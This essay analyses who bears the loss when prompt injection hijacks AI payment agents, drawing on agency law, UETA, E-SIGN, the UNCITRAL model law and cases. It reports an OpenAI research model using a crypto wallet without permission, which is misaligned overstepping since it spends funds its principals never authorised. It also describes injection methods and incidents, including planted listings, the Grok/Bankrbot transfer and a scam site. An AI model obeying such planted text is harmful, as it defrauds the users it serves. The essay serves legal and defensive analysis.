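# Who bears the loss when a hijacked AI agent acts on injected instructions

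## What goes wrong when an AI agent is hijacked, and who can end up out of pocket?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions for someone, such as making purchases or payments. Consumers use agents to compare and order products, and companies use them to pay suppliers, answer customers and quote prices. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants for a user, so far only after the user approves each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects this approval step to be dropped, because an agent that has to ask every time saves its user very little.

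An AI agent that can make payments may pay the wrong person. One way this happens is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. An agent carrying out injected instructions is called a hijacked agent. The victim can seldom find the person who planted the text, and a thief who is found may have no money left to repay the victim. The law then has to decide which honest party bears the loss.

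### How planted text turns into a purchase

An agent works in a loop. It adds each page, document or message it takes in to a running record of the task, and the model picks the next action based on everything in that record. The record includes the user's request and every product review and email the agent has opened since. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this mixing: the agent cannot reliably treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data, so both can influence what it does next. An attacker therefore only needs to write somewhere the agent will read. In an online shop, reviews and product descriptions will do. For offices, the law firm Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* lists emails, documents, calendar invitations and customer support tickets, among others.

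Injected text can redirect an agent without looking like a command. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added a single factual claim about stock or product lineage to a shop listing, and in 73% of trials on one line of Google models the agent switched from the cheaper item to a more expensive one. That is close to ordinary false advertising, so a court might reasonably wonder whether the agent was hijacked or deceived, as a human shopper could have been.

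The attacker doesn't need to break into an account, because the user has already logged the agent in or given it a card. After reading the planted text, the agent uses that access through the normal checkout. The merchant's log contains a valid login and an order in the usual form, and the bank's log contains a payment from its customer's account.

Newer payment systems add signatures, but these give limited protection. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user allowed an AI agent to buy or pay. But the agent reads the planted text before anyone signs the purchase, so according to *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), the resulting mandate is cryptographically valid but does not match what the user wanted. AP2's designers accept this, and its security document, quoted by Louck and colleagues, states that "preventing prompt injection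 attacks is infeasible". The protocol instead tries to limit the damage with constraints such as a price range or a list of permitted payees. Those constraints work only if someone fills them in, and AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them out.

After a hijacking, it can be hard for anyone to establish what the user had asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference in November that a bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) points out that a shop may recognise the company behind an agent but be unable to identify the particular agent that placed the order. Users may not notice anything wrong at first. Wang and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the user in a mock online shop, with agents running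 on 2025 models. About half the attacks succeeded, and most left the user's errand apparently complete.

### Hijack, error and stolen credentials

A hijack, an agent's own mistake and a thief's use of a stolen password can all leave similar records, but the law may treat them quite differently.

A mistake involves no attacker. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, even though the user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered. In a real and larger mistake, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a crypto token, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a reported error. Because an outsider's message prompted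 the transfer, it can be hard to distinguish such a mistake from a hijacking, but the stranger had openly asked for a small sum and the agent sent the excess in error. Agents can also do wrong when no outsider is involved. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that used a crypto wallet without permission in June 2026 to pay the fees for testing an app. The tokens were test money with little real value.

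With stolen credentials, the person acting is an impostor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, reports on malware that poses as a trading agent and replaces the victim's crypto wallets with copies that send the passwords to the attackers. Whoever then empties the wallet is someone the owner never chose to let in. The retailer or bank may be unable to tell. Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-verification company, makes that point about hacked shopping accounts in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

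A hijack resembles a mistake in that the user chose the agent and gave it access, but it also resembles a theft because the agent is serving a stranger's purpose. Chanté Eliaszadeh, a lawyer interviewed in *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026), thinks a court applying the US rules on consumers' electronic payments could liken an injected payment to the theft of account credentials, which would make it unauthorised. She thinks it could also hold that users who hand an agent their credentials have supplied the means of access themselves. "No regulator or court has resolved this question," she said.

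### Documented incidents

The clearest reported hijack to move real money took place on May 4, 2026, and involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transfers on request. A user of the social network X induced Grok to post a reply that Bankrbot processed as a payment order. Bankrbot then sent three billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok to the attacker's wallet, although nobody had stolen a key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the value at $155,000 to $200,000, while Hua and colleagues put it at about $150,000.

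Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, told users that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the rest was a matter to discuss with the token's community. The developer also said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of chain, but that a rewrite had dropped the block. According to 0xDeployer, whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and the staff of Bankr and xAI do not. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* names both companies as alleged developers of the systems involved and lists holders of the token among those harmed. Most of the money came back by informal arrangement, so nobody had to settle whose loss it was. The case was also unusual because it involved no merchant or bank, and the form of payment was one that nobody can reverse once it has gone through.

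Attackers have also planted instructions for AI agents on real web pages. Google and the security company Forcepoint have both published evidence of this, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a live scam site made to look like software documentation, with hidden text that presented a $3 payment as a routine step towards getting an access key. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and sent it to the site in a sandbox with no real funds. It ran the agent on 26 models, four of which made the payment.

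The experiment does not show that any real user's agent has paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects it came from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment page to human developers, so a payment could have come from a person rather than an agent. Injected payments are possible and criminals are attempting them, but there is still little public evidence that ordinary consumers or companies have lost money this way.

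### The parties and three cases

Six kinds of party can be involved when the money goes missing:

- The attacker plants the text, and may collect the money or the goods, or gain nothing at all.
- The principal is the person or company for whom the agent acts. This may be a consumer, the user, or a deployer, meaning a business that puts an AI agent to work in its own operations. The money usually leaves the principal's account first.
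- The provider builds or runs the agent and supplies it to users or deployers. It loses if they can recover from it, which its contract terms will usually try to limit.
- The counterparty is on the other side of the agent's transaction, for instance as merchant, supplier or buyer. It loses if it has to give a refund, or if it parts with goods and goes unpaid.
- The bank or card issuer carries out the payment. It is out of pocket if it has to refund its customer and cannot get the money back from anyone else.
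- An insurer pays if one of the others holds a policy that covers the event.

Shumaker expects a single fraudulent payment to cause disputes among several of these parties. Wagman considers a similar list of parties for cases where an agent misjudges what its user wants, and finds that no rule determines who bears the loss.

How the loss falls depends a good deal on the kind of transaction, as three invented cases illustrate.

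In the shopping case, a consumer asks an agent to buy a kettle for no more than $100. An outsider has planted text in a product listing, and after reading it the agent buys a $900 espresso machine from an honest merchant. The limit was only in the consumer's request, and nothing at the checkout enforced it. The merchant has shipped the machine and been paid. The consumer's real loss may be well under $900 if the merchant accepts a return or the consumer can resell the machine. The switch from a kettle to an espresso machine at nine times the limit is more extreme than the results of experiments so far. *AgentLAB* (2026) found that planted text moved a shopping agent towards options two to three times more expensive, and in one run the agent paid $49.99 after seeing a price of $13.71.

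In the invoice case, a company's payables agent, which pays its suppliers' bills, reads a doctored invoice and sends $48,000 to a thief. The real supplier is still unpaid, and the company has no goods to return for a refund. Either the company pays a second time, the supplier bears the loss, or a bank or insurer covers it. Some recent models would have resisted. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models operated a crypto wallet and both ignored a spoofed invoice. But both also proposed a deposit into a fake service described in planted documentation. The researchers had told the models that they were working on a test network, which may have made them more careful than in real use.

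In the price case, the attacker is a customer who plants text that makes a seller's sales agent accept $1 for costly goods. The customer then resells the goods to someone who knows nothing of the trick. The seller wants the goods back, but the second buyer has paid for them.

### Two innocent parties

Lawyers describe dealings through an agent as a triangle of principal, agent and third party. When a human agent exceeds instructions, the other parties can sue the agent. Software owns nothing and cannot be a defendant, so the dispute is between the principal and the third party. In the shopping case those are the consumer and the merchant, neither of whom acted dishonestly. In the invoice case they are the company and its supplier, and perhaps its bank. In the price case the third party is the crook, and the dispute is between the seller and a later purchaser who never dealt with the agent.

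In each case, the law faces the old question of which of two innocent parties should bear a loss that a dishonest third party caused. The argument for placing it on the principal is that the principal chose the agent, gave it the means to pay and could have set tighter limits. But a merchant that can take back an unopened machine and resell it may be able to undo the harm for the price of postage. Commercial law tends to start by favouring the merchant. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* notes that the law's preference for certainty in transactions favours letting counterparties rely on agreements that an AI enters into, though the article is discussing AI contracts in general, not those that result from injected instructions.

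As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who bears the loss from an injected purchase or payment, and the nearest rulings concern other issues. One US court barred a litigant from filing electronically because he had hidden instructions to AI systems in a court document, which SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) calls the first known sanction of its kind. Another ruling, covered in PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn’t a Hacker* (2026), dealt with an AI browser's access to a website. For now, any answer has to be worked out from older rules that courts made for human agents, forged payment orders and goods obtained by fraud. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) takes the same view of payments. It says that common-law principles apply case by case where the statutes leave gaps, and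 that the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In the shopping case, the records are a typed request with a $100 limit and an order for $900 with nothing irregular about its form.

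## Does the law treat an AI agent's acts as its user's acts?

In the shopping case, the merchant will treat the $900 order as the consumer's own. If the consumer had sent a human assistant to buy the kettle, a court would apply agency law, the rules on when one person's dealings bind another. An AI agent does similar work, but US law does not recognise it as a legal agent. Courts have to connect its acts to a person some other way, and the US statutes that help them do so were written when software mostly did what its owner had set it to do.

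### Why software is not a legal agent

The usual reference for US agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Under its definition, agency requires two persons to agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Section 1.04 limits "person" to individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. According to the commentary, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

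Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this as the apparent consensus. He also points out that the commentary's words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances, and that the commentary cites only one supporting article and no earlier work that took the other side.

The exclusion has practical reasons. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot consent to work for anyone, and that the threat of a lawsuit does not restrain it as it would a person. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on sending a document, spends $150, and has to pay the extra $50. By the same reasoning, a human assistant who bought the espresso machine could owe the consumer $800. The consumer has no such remedy against an AI agent, so it matters much more whether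 the order binds the consumer.

### What the US statutes provide

The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), issued by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by a person. An AI shopping agent easily fits this definition. The word "agent" is misleading, though, because the official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool, and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might become able to learn from experience and act autonomously,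 and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

Under section 14, a contract can form between two electronic agents "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, in the words of Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*. The *Maine Revised Statutes* contain the companion rule for a person dealing with an electronic agent. So the consumer cannot get out of buying the espresso machine merely by proving that no human saw the order. But section 14 establishes only that a contract can form, and does not determine whose contract it is.

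Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". New Jersey Statutes' *Attribution, effect of electronic records, signatures* follows the uniform text in allowing proof of this in any manner, including evidence that a security procedure worked. The official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's acts. It also says that a party may need evidence from a security procedure to overcome a claim that a hacker intervened, which suggests that the drafters did not regard a hacker's message as the act of the business it seemed to come from. An injected order is hard to classify under these rules because a stranger caused it, but it passes the security checks because the user's own agent placed it.

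Even an order attributable to the consumer may not have the effect the merchant wants, since section 9 leaves its effect to the context and surrounding circumstances. The consumer could also dispute the signature. The National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* explains that electronic assent under UETA requires an intent to agree, and that whoever wants to enforce an online contract has to prove it. The consumer never intended to agree to a $900 purchase. The merchant would reply that the consumer intended the agent to place an order, and that this is enough.

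Maryland's separate statute on transactions in computer information is more explicit than section 9. As reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, the statute attributes the acts of a person's electronic agent to that person, and puts the burden of proof on the party relying on the attribution. This wording still does not distinguish an agent working for its owner from one following a stranger's injected instructions.

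Section 10 of UETA, which deals with errors, may not help the consumer whose agent placed the espresso order. It lets an individual who makes a mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent avoid the transaction if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must also notify the other side promptly, return the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. This rule covers mistakes the individual made, such as typing 10 instead of 1, but the espresso order came from the consumer's own agent. Many checkouts also have a confirmation page that the agent could have used to cancel. If this rule does not apply, section 10 leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract.

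The federal counterpart is the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, usually called E-SIGN. Under 15 USC 7001(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action "is legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN contains no test for attribution. TinyFish, a software company's online magazine, notes that the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill treated attribution as a matter for existing common law. A court in a hijacking case must therefore return to the common law, where the Restatement's commentary calls the program an instrument of its user but does not address outsiders who influence it.

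### The UNCITRAL model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting is the most recent international text, and it was written with AI in mind. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it, but it is more specific than the US statutes about outputs that nobody wanted.

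Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Businesses may soon have standard wording for such agreements. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out model terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which has yet to approve them. Without an agreed procedure, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A surprising outcome does not by itself defeat attribution.

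A user whose agent was hijacked could rely on the words "for that purpose". The guide's test is who has the strongest link to the action, and its factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. In the invoice case, the company deployed the agent, but the thief chose where the money went and received it. One could say that the thief was the one using the system for the purpose of that payment.

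The rest of the guide makes this argument difficult. The user need not know about the system's individual operations, and the guide lists third-party interference among the causes of unexpected actions under article 8. That article applies only once the action has been attributed to a party to the contract. The drafters therefore seem to have expected that users would often be responsible for outputs an outsider had interfered with, and would need article 8 for relief.

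The guide's starting point is that anyone who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Article 8, which is optional for countries that enact the model law, softens this. It prevents the other party to the contract from relying on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

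In the price case, the customer planted the text and knew that the seller did not expect to sell at $1, so the customer could not hold the seller to the sale. In the shopping case, an honest merchant could hold the consumer to the order. Even if the consumer could not have expected a $900 espresso machine, the order looked ordinary, so the merchant had no reason to know that. The consumer might still object that a principle about the risks of trade should not apply to someone buying a kettle for home use, and consumer protection law could help where it applies.

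### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

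Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission "remarkable" (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

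*Moffatt* is good authority against blaming the software, though the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts. It is much weaker authority on hijacking, because nobody had tampered with the chatbot and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on a lack of reasonable care. A company whose chatbot gave false information because of planted text could accept the tribunal's reasoning and still argue that it had taken reasonable care. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether a chatbot could commit the airline to a contract.

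### When a stranger caused the output

According to Blycha and colleagues, the AI agent maker Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 filing that it is unclear whether and when an agent's actions could create binding obligations for its user. No court has decided a case on injected purchases, so a court could approach the problem in two ways.

On the tool view, the user is responsible for everything the tool does. In the shopping case, the consumer therefore owes $900 unless a separate doctrine, such as mistake, undoes the contract. The $100 limit was a private instruction to the consumer's own equipment, and the merchant is not responsible for the equipment's failure to follow it. The tool view is the more natural reading of UETA's comments. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore court likewise held a company to trades that its software had made and no human had foreseen.

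But the tool view depends on knowing who was using the tool. If a burglar orders an espresso machine on someone's phone, the order is not the owner's act merely because the phone is theirs. It is harder to say who is using a hijacked agent. In the Grok incident, an outsider started the transfer, so it seems reasonable to regard that outsider as the user. The kettle buyer, however, had sent the agent shopping, and it was still doing that task when it read the planted text. I expect a court that adopts the tool view to attribute the agent's espresso machine order to the kettle buyer, and to be much less sure about the Grok transfer.

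On the agency view, courts treat the AI agent like a human agent, and the user answers only for acts within the agent's authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and what the agent could reasonably take those instructions to include. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss says only that a document must reach a distant office by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to pick a $150 courier over cheaper ones. The consumer's instructions were much narrower, and buying an espresso machine at nine times the limit is well outside them. The planted text cannot extend the agent's authority, because it did not come from the consumer.

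The merchant would then have to show apparent authority, meaning that it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to make the purchase, because of something the consumer said or did. If it can, the consumer owes the $900. Otherwise, the sale does not bind the consumer, and the merchant has to take the machine back, unless the consumer later accepts the purchase.

The two views are closer in practice than they sound. A tool view with an exception like article 8 protects the user when the merchant should have realised that something was wrong, and on the agency view such a merchant would struggle to prove apparent authority. The main difference is the burden of proof. On the tool view, the order binds the consumer unless the consumer can show a reason to undo it, while on the agency view the merchant has to show why an order outside the consumer's instructions should bind the consumer.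 This burden could decide the case when the only records are a chat and a routine order.

### Should courts borrow from agency law?

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether the law should treat a software agent's acts as its user's, and Kolt reviews much of the debate. On one side, Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act directly against their instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law to software grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

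Other scholars think the analogy fails. Anthony Bellia argues that if bots had actual authority, the relationship would no longer be recognisable as one of principal and agent. Shawn Bayern thinks agency law needlessly complicates the treatment of unexpected actions by algorithms. Simon Chesterman raises the most serious objection for hijacking. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, and this rule is workable because the agent is liable instead. Software cannot be sued, so treating it as an agent can excuse the consumer and leave the merchant with only the attacker to sue.

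This is a good reason not to copy agency law wholesale, but it doesn't show that the consumer should always pay. A court could still ask whether the merchant had reason to be suspicious.

Kolt takes no position on whether agency law applies directly. He thinks AI agents are more than tools, and uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to them, including unclear authority and disloyalty. He argues that the usual remedies, such as rewards, monitoring and penalties, may not work on software, and that lawmakers need to allocate liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents. His analysis is useful for designing new rules, but a judge could not use it to decide the espresso machine case.

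Desai and Riedl also use agency law only by analogy, but they criticise Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties who deal with agents. If principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely deal with an agent. A consumer whose agent was hijacked could similarly keep the espresso machine if it turned out to be a bargain, or plead the $100 limit if it did not.

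Their preferred solution is mostly technical. Human agents can misstate their authority, but before a merchant accepts an order, software can show whom it acts for and what it is authorised to do. That would have stopped the espresso purchase if the merchant's system had received the $100 limit at checkout and enforced it. Such checks are not yet standard. Some banks have started blocking outside agents from customer accounts. Blycha and colleagues quote Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who says there is no agreed way for a bank to verify an agent or what its customer authorised.

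## Can a counterparty enforce a deal made by a hijacked agent?

On the agency view, the merchant can enforce the $900 espresso order only if the agent had apparent authority, because the order was outside the kettle buyer's instructions. US courts have not definitively decided whether a business is responsible for an AI agent that exceeds its set limits, according to *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an April 2026 briefing from the law firm Venable. The rules for human agents are much better settled, and courts could apply most of them to a hijacked agent without much difficulty.

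### What the merchant has to prove

Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Section 3.03 repeats this test. To rely on apparent authority, the merchant must therefore have had good reason to believe that the agent could act for the consumer, and that belief must come from something the consumer said or did.

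Under section 1.03, a manifestation can be words or other conduct. The consumer need not have addressed the merchant directly, because giving someone a job that normally carries a certain power can be enough. The UK Supreme Court made this point in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, a 2023 case about a customer whom fraudsters had tricked into sending them money. The court discussed an underwriter named Burnand, who had written a policy to serve his own interests. His principals had made him their underwriting agent, which was enough to represent that he could write policies of the usual kind.

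Under *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's own acts. In *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a trampoline company tried to hold a parent to a waiver that somebody else had signed, saying it had reasonably believed that the signer was acting for the parent. The New Jersey appeals court held that the evidence so far did not entitle the company to enforce the waiver.

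The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests looking at the permissions and credentials an AI agent received and at how the principal presented the agent's authority to counterparties. Another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, says a consumer's setup and use of a shopping agent might create apparent authority, but that the question is unsettled.

The type of checkout could make a difference. If the consumer opened an account with the merchant, saved a card there and later gave the agent the password, the consumer has dealt with the merchant directly, and the account terms may make the account holder responsible for orders. If the agent instead checks out as a guest and types in a card number, the merchant has never heard from the consumer. It would have to argue that giving the agent the card was itself a manifestation. A court might accept that, but a thief can also enter a valid card number, so the number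 alone doesn't show that the consumer authorized the purchase.

Apparent authority also depends on what the merchant believed, and a merchant can hardly have a belief about the authority of an agent it doesn't know about. An agent that uses the consumer's own login can look exactly like the consumer. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes an English case in which an impostor slipped into an email negotiation. The High Court held that apparent authority did not apply because buyer and seller each thought they were dealing directly with the other. A consumer could cite this case against the merchant. The merchant would reply that the consumer chose the agent, whereas the seller in that case never chose the impostor.

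A court would probably look for another basis for enforcing the deal, such as estoppel or the tool view, because it would be odd if merchants had weaker rights when an agent failed to identify itself. But some merchants do not want agents. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that logged in to users' accounts, and won an injunction that is on hold during an appeal. A merchant that bans agents would find it awkward to argue that it relied on an agent's authority.

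The last element, reasonableness, is usually easy to satisfy for a routine order. An order for one espresso machine at its normal price, shipped to the cardholder's home, would not surprise any retailer, but an order for forty shipped to a freight depot might.

### Private limits and old permissions

If the merchant can prove these elements, the $100 limit does not help the consumer. According to *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, actual authority depends solely on what the principal and agent have agreed. Apparent authority exists to protect third parties because they cannot see that agreement. If private limits bound merchants, they would have to investigate the instructions behind every order, and a principal who regretted a purchase could invent a limit afterwards.

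The limit would count if the merchant had received it, for instance in a signed mandate, because the merchant could not then reasonably believe the agent was allowed to spend $900.

For the same reason, apparent authority can outlast the agent's permission to act. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has ordered parts from the same distributor every week for a year. On Monday the company finds planted text in the agent's inbox and withdraws its permission to buy. Nobody tells the distributor or cancels the agent's login, and on Tuesday the agent orders another $20,000 of parts. Under section 3.11, ending the actual authority does not by itself end the apparent authority, which lasts until the distributor can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. The company would therefore probably have to pay. A company that discovers a hijacking needs to warn its regular suppliers as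 well as fix the agent.

### Estoppel

Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person who made no manifestation of authority can still be liable to a third party that justifiably changed its position because it believed a transaction was on that person's account. The person is liable if they intentionally or carelessly caused the belief, or if they knew of it and its likely effect and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

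This rule suits an agent that uses the consumer's login, because the merchant only has to believe that the order was for the consumer's account and does not need to know that an agent placed it. Proving that the consumer was careless is harder. A consumer who gives an agent a card with no limit and turns off purchase confirmations looks careless, but one who uses a popular product with its standard settings probably does not. This is especially so when the designers of Google's payment protocol consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection.

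Estoppel may also be worth less to the merchant than apparent authority, which makes the consumer a party to a $900 sale. Estoppel protects a merchant that has changed its position to its detriment, and if the machine comes back unopened, the merchant may have lost little more than postage. The two doctrines don't always differ this clearly, since the Ninth Circuit's instruction also requires detrimental reliance for apparent agency.

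English law gives merchants less help against careless principals. Hill Dickinson notes that the common law has so far not recognised estoppel by negligence, and that enabling someone to commit a fraud does not by itself create apparent authority.

### Employee or stolen stamp?

Because there are no cases on hijacked agents, each side will look for a comparison that helps it. A merchant would probably compare the agent to an employee deceived by an outsider. If a forged memo leads a company's purchasing clerk to order fifty desks from a regular supplier, the company will usually have to pay, because ordering furniture is part of the clerk's job and the supplier had no way to see the memo.

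This describes the shopping case well. The agent was carrying out the consumer's task when it read the planted text, and the merchant had no more reason to know about the deception than the desk supplier did. The comparison is even closer when the planted text is a false statement of fact, like the claims that Louck and colleagues added to shop listings. It is weaker on prevention, because an employer can train a clerk to call before acting on a strange memo, while a consumer cannot retrain a language model and may not know that a product review can redirect it.

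A deceived employee may even have actual authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to act. In the invoice case, the company told its agent to pay suppliers' bills, and the doctored invoice looked like one. Software may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but a court could ask whether a careful clerk with the same instructions would have paid. If so, the company may have authorised the payment, which would matter in a dispute with its bank. The kettle buyer's instructions were too specific for this argument to work.

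The merchant could also compare the agent to a disloyal employee. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co* (1912). Mrs Lloyd owned two cottages and had lent £450 on a mortgage, and she asked a firm of solicitors how to earn more from them. She dealt with the managing clerk, Sandles, who ran the firm's property work without supervision. He gave her two documents, which she signed without reading because she thought she had to sign them to sell the cottages. The documents transferred the cottages and the loan to Sandles, who used both to raise money for himself.

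The firm's owner was honest and gained nothing from the fraud, but the House of Lords held the firm liable because Sandles had been doing the kind of business it employed him to do. Lord Loreburn rejected the argument that an employer escapes liability whenever the agent intends to keep the proceeds, since "nearly every rogue intends to do that."

*Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* gives the modern explanation. No sane principal would authorise an agent to rob him, so a dishonest agent has no actual authority, but the agent can still have apparent authority when dealing with innocent people. The consumer therefore cannot defeat the merchant's claim just by proving that the agent was serving a stranger. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent has no dishonest motive of its own, and the consumer cannot dismiss it for disloyalty and sue it for the money. Mrs Lloyd, as a client, had also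 trusted the firm with her property, whereas a retailer filling a routine order has not placed that kind of trust in the consumer.

The consumer would prefer to compare the agent to a stolen signature stamp. If a burglar steals a company's stamp and signs an order with it, the company never gave the burglar any role, so the order does not bind it unless its own carelessness misled the supplier. As with the stamp, a stranger caused the consumer's purchase. The comparison fits the Grok transfer, which an outsider started, better than the shopping case.

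In the shopping case, nobody took the agent away from the consumer. An agent that planted text diverts partway through an errand is most like a deceived employee. The comparison to a stamp becomes more persuasive as the outsider takes over more of the transaction, for instance by starting it and choosing the delivery address.

### Liability as a deterrent

Courts have mostly justified apparent authority by the needs of trade. In the 1904 Burnand case, the English Court of Appeal thought business would be impossible if everyone who dealt with an agent had to inquire into the agent's motives. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* relies more on fairness between the parties. It argues that principals who choose to act through agents should bear the foreseeable consequences as well as enjoy the benefits of that choice.

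The U.S. Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *American Soc. of M. E.'s v. Hydrolevel Corp.* adds an argument about deterrence. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes safety codes for boilers. A company that made a boiler safety device arranged for someone to send ASME a question about the boiler code, and the chairman of an ASME subcommittee wrote a reply that in effect declared a device made by a rival, Hydrolevel, unsafe. The company used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage.

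ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had ratified its officials' conduct or they had meant to benefit it. The majority held it liable because the officials had acted with apparent authority. It reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent misconduct by all its agents, and that the threat of liability would give it a strong incentive to do so. A rule based on ratification would discourage such steps, because ASME could avoid liability by staying ignorant of what its agents did.

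There is some evidence that the incentive worked. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing its code interpretations and apparently checking them much more closely. But three justices dissented, partly because the result seemed unfair. The trial court had entered a judgment of more than $7 million against a nonprofit that gained nothing from the scheme, while the two companies that benefited had settled for a total of $800,000. An appeals court had already ordered the damages recalculated.

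*Hydrolevel* was an antitrust case, and the majority was deciding what would best serve the antitrust laws, so a merchant cannot treat it as authority for enforcing a contract. But its reasoning applies quite well to a company with a payables agent, because the company can restrict payees and amounts for every payment the agent makes. It is less persuasive for the kettle buyer, who can use whatever controls the provider offers but cannot redesign the agent. The provider could redesign it, and a merchant could remove planted text from its own pages, but apparent authority gives neither a direct incentive to do so.

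### When a counterparty has to ask questions

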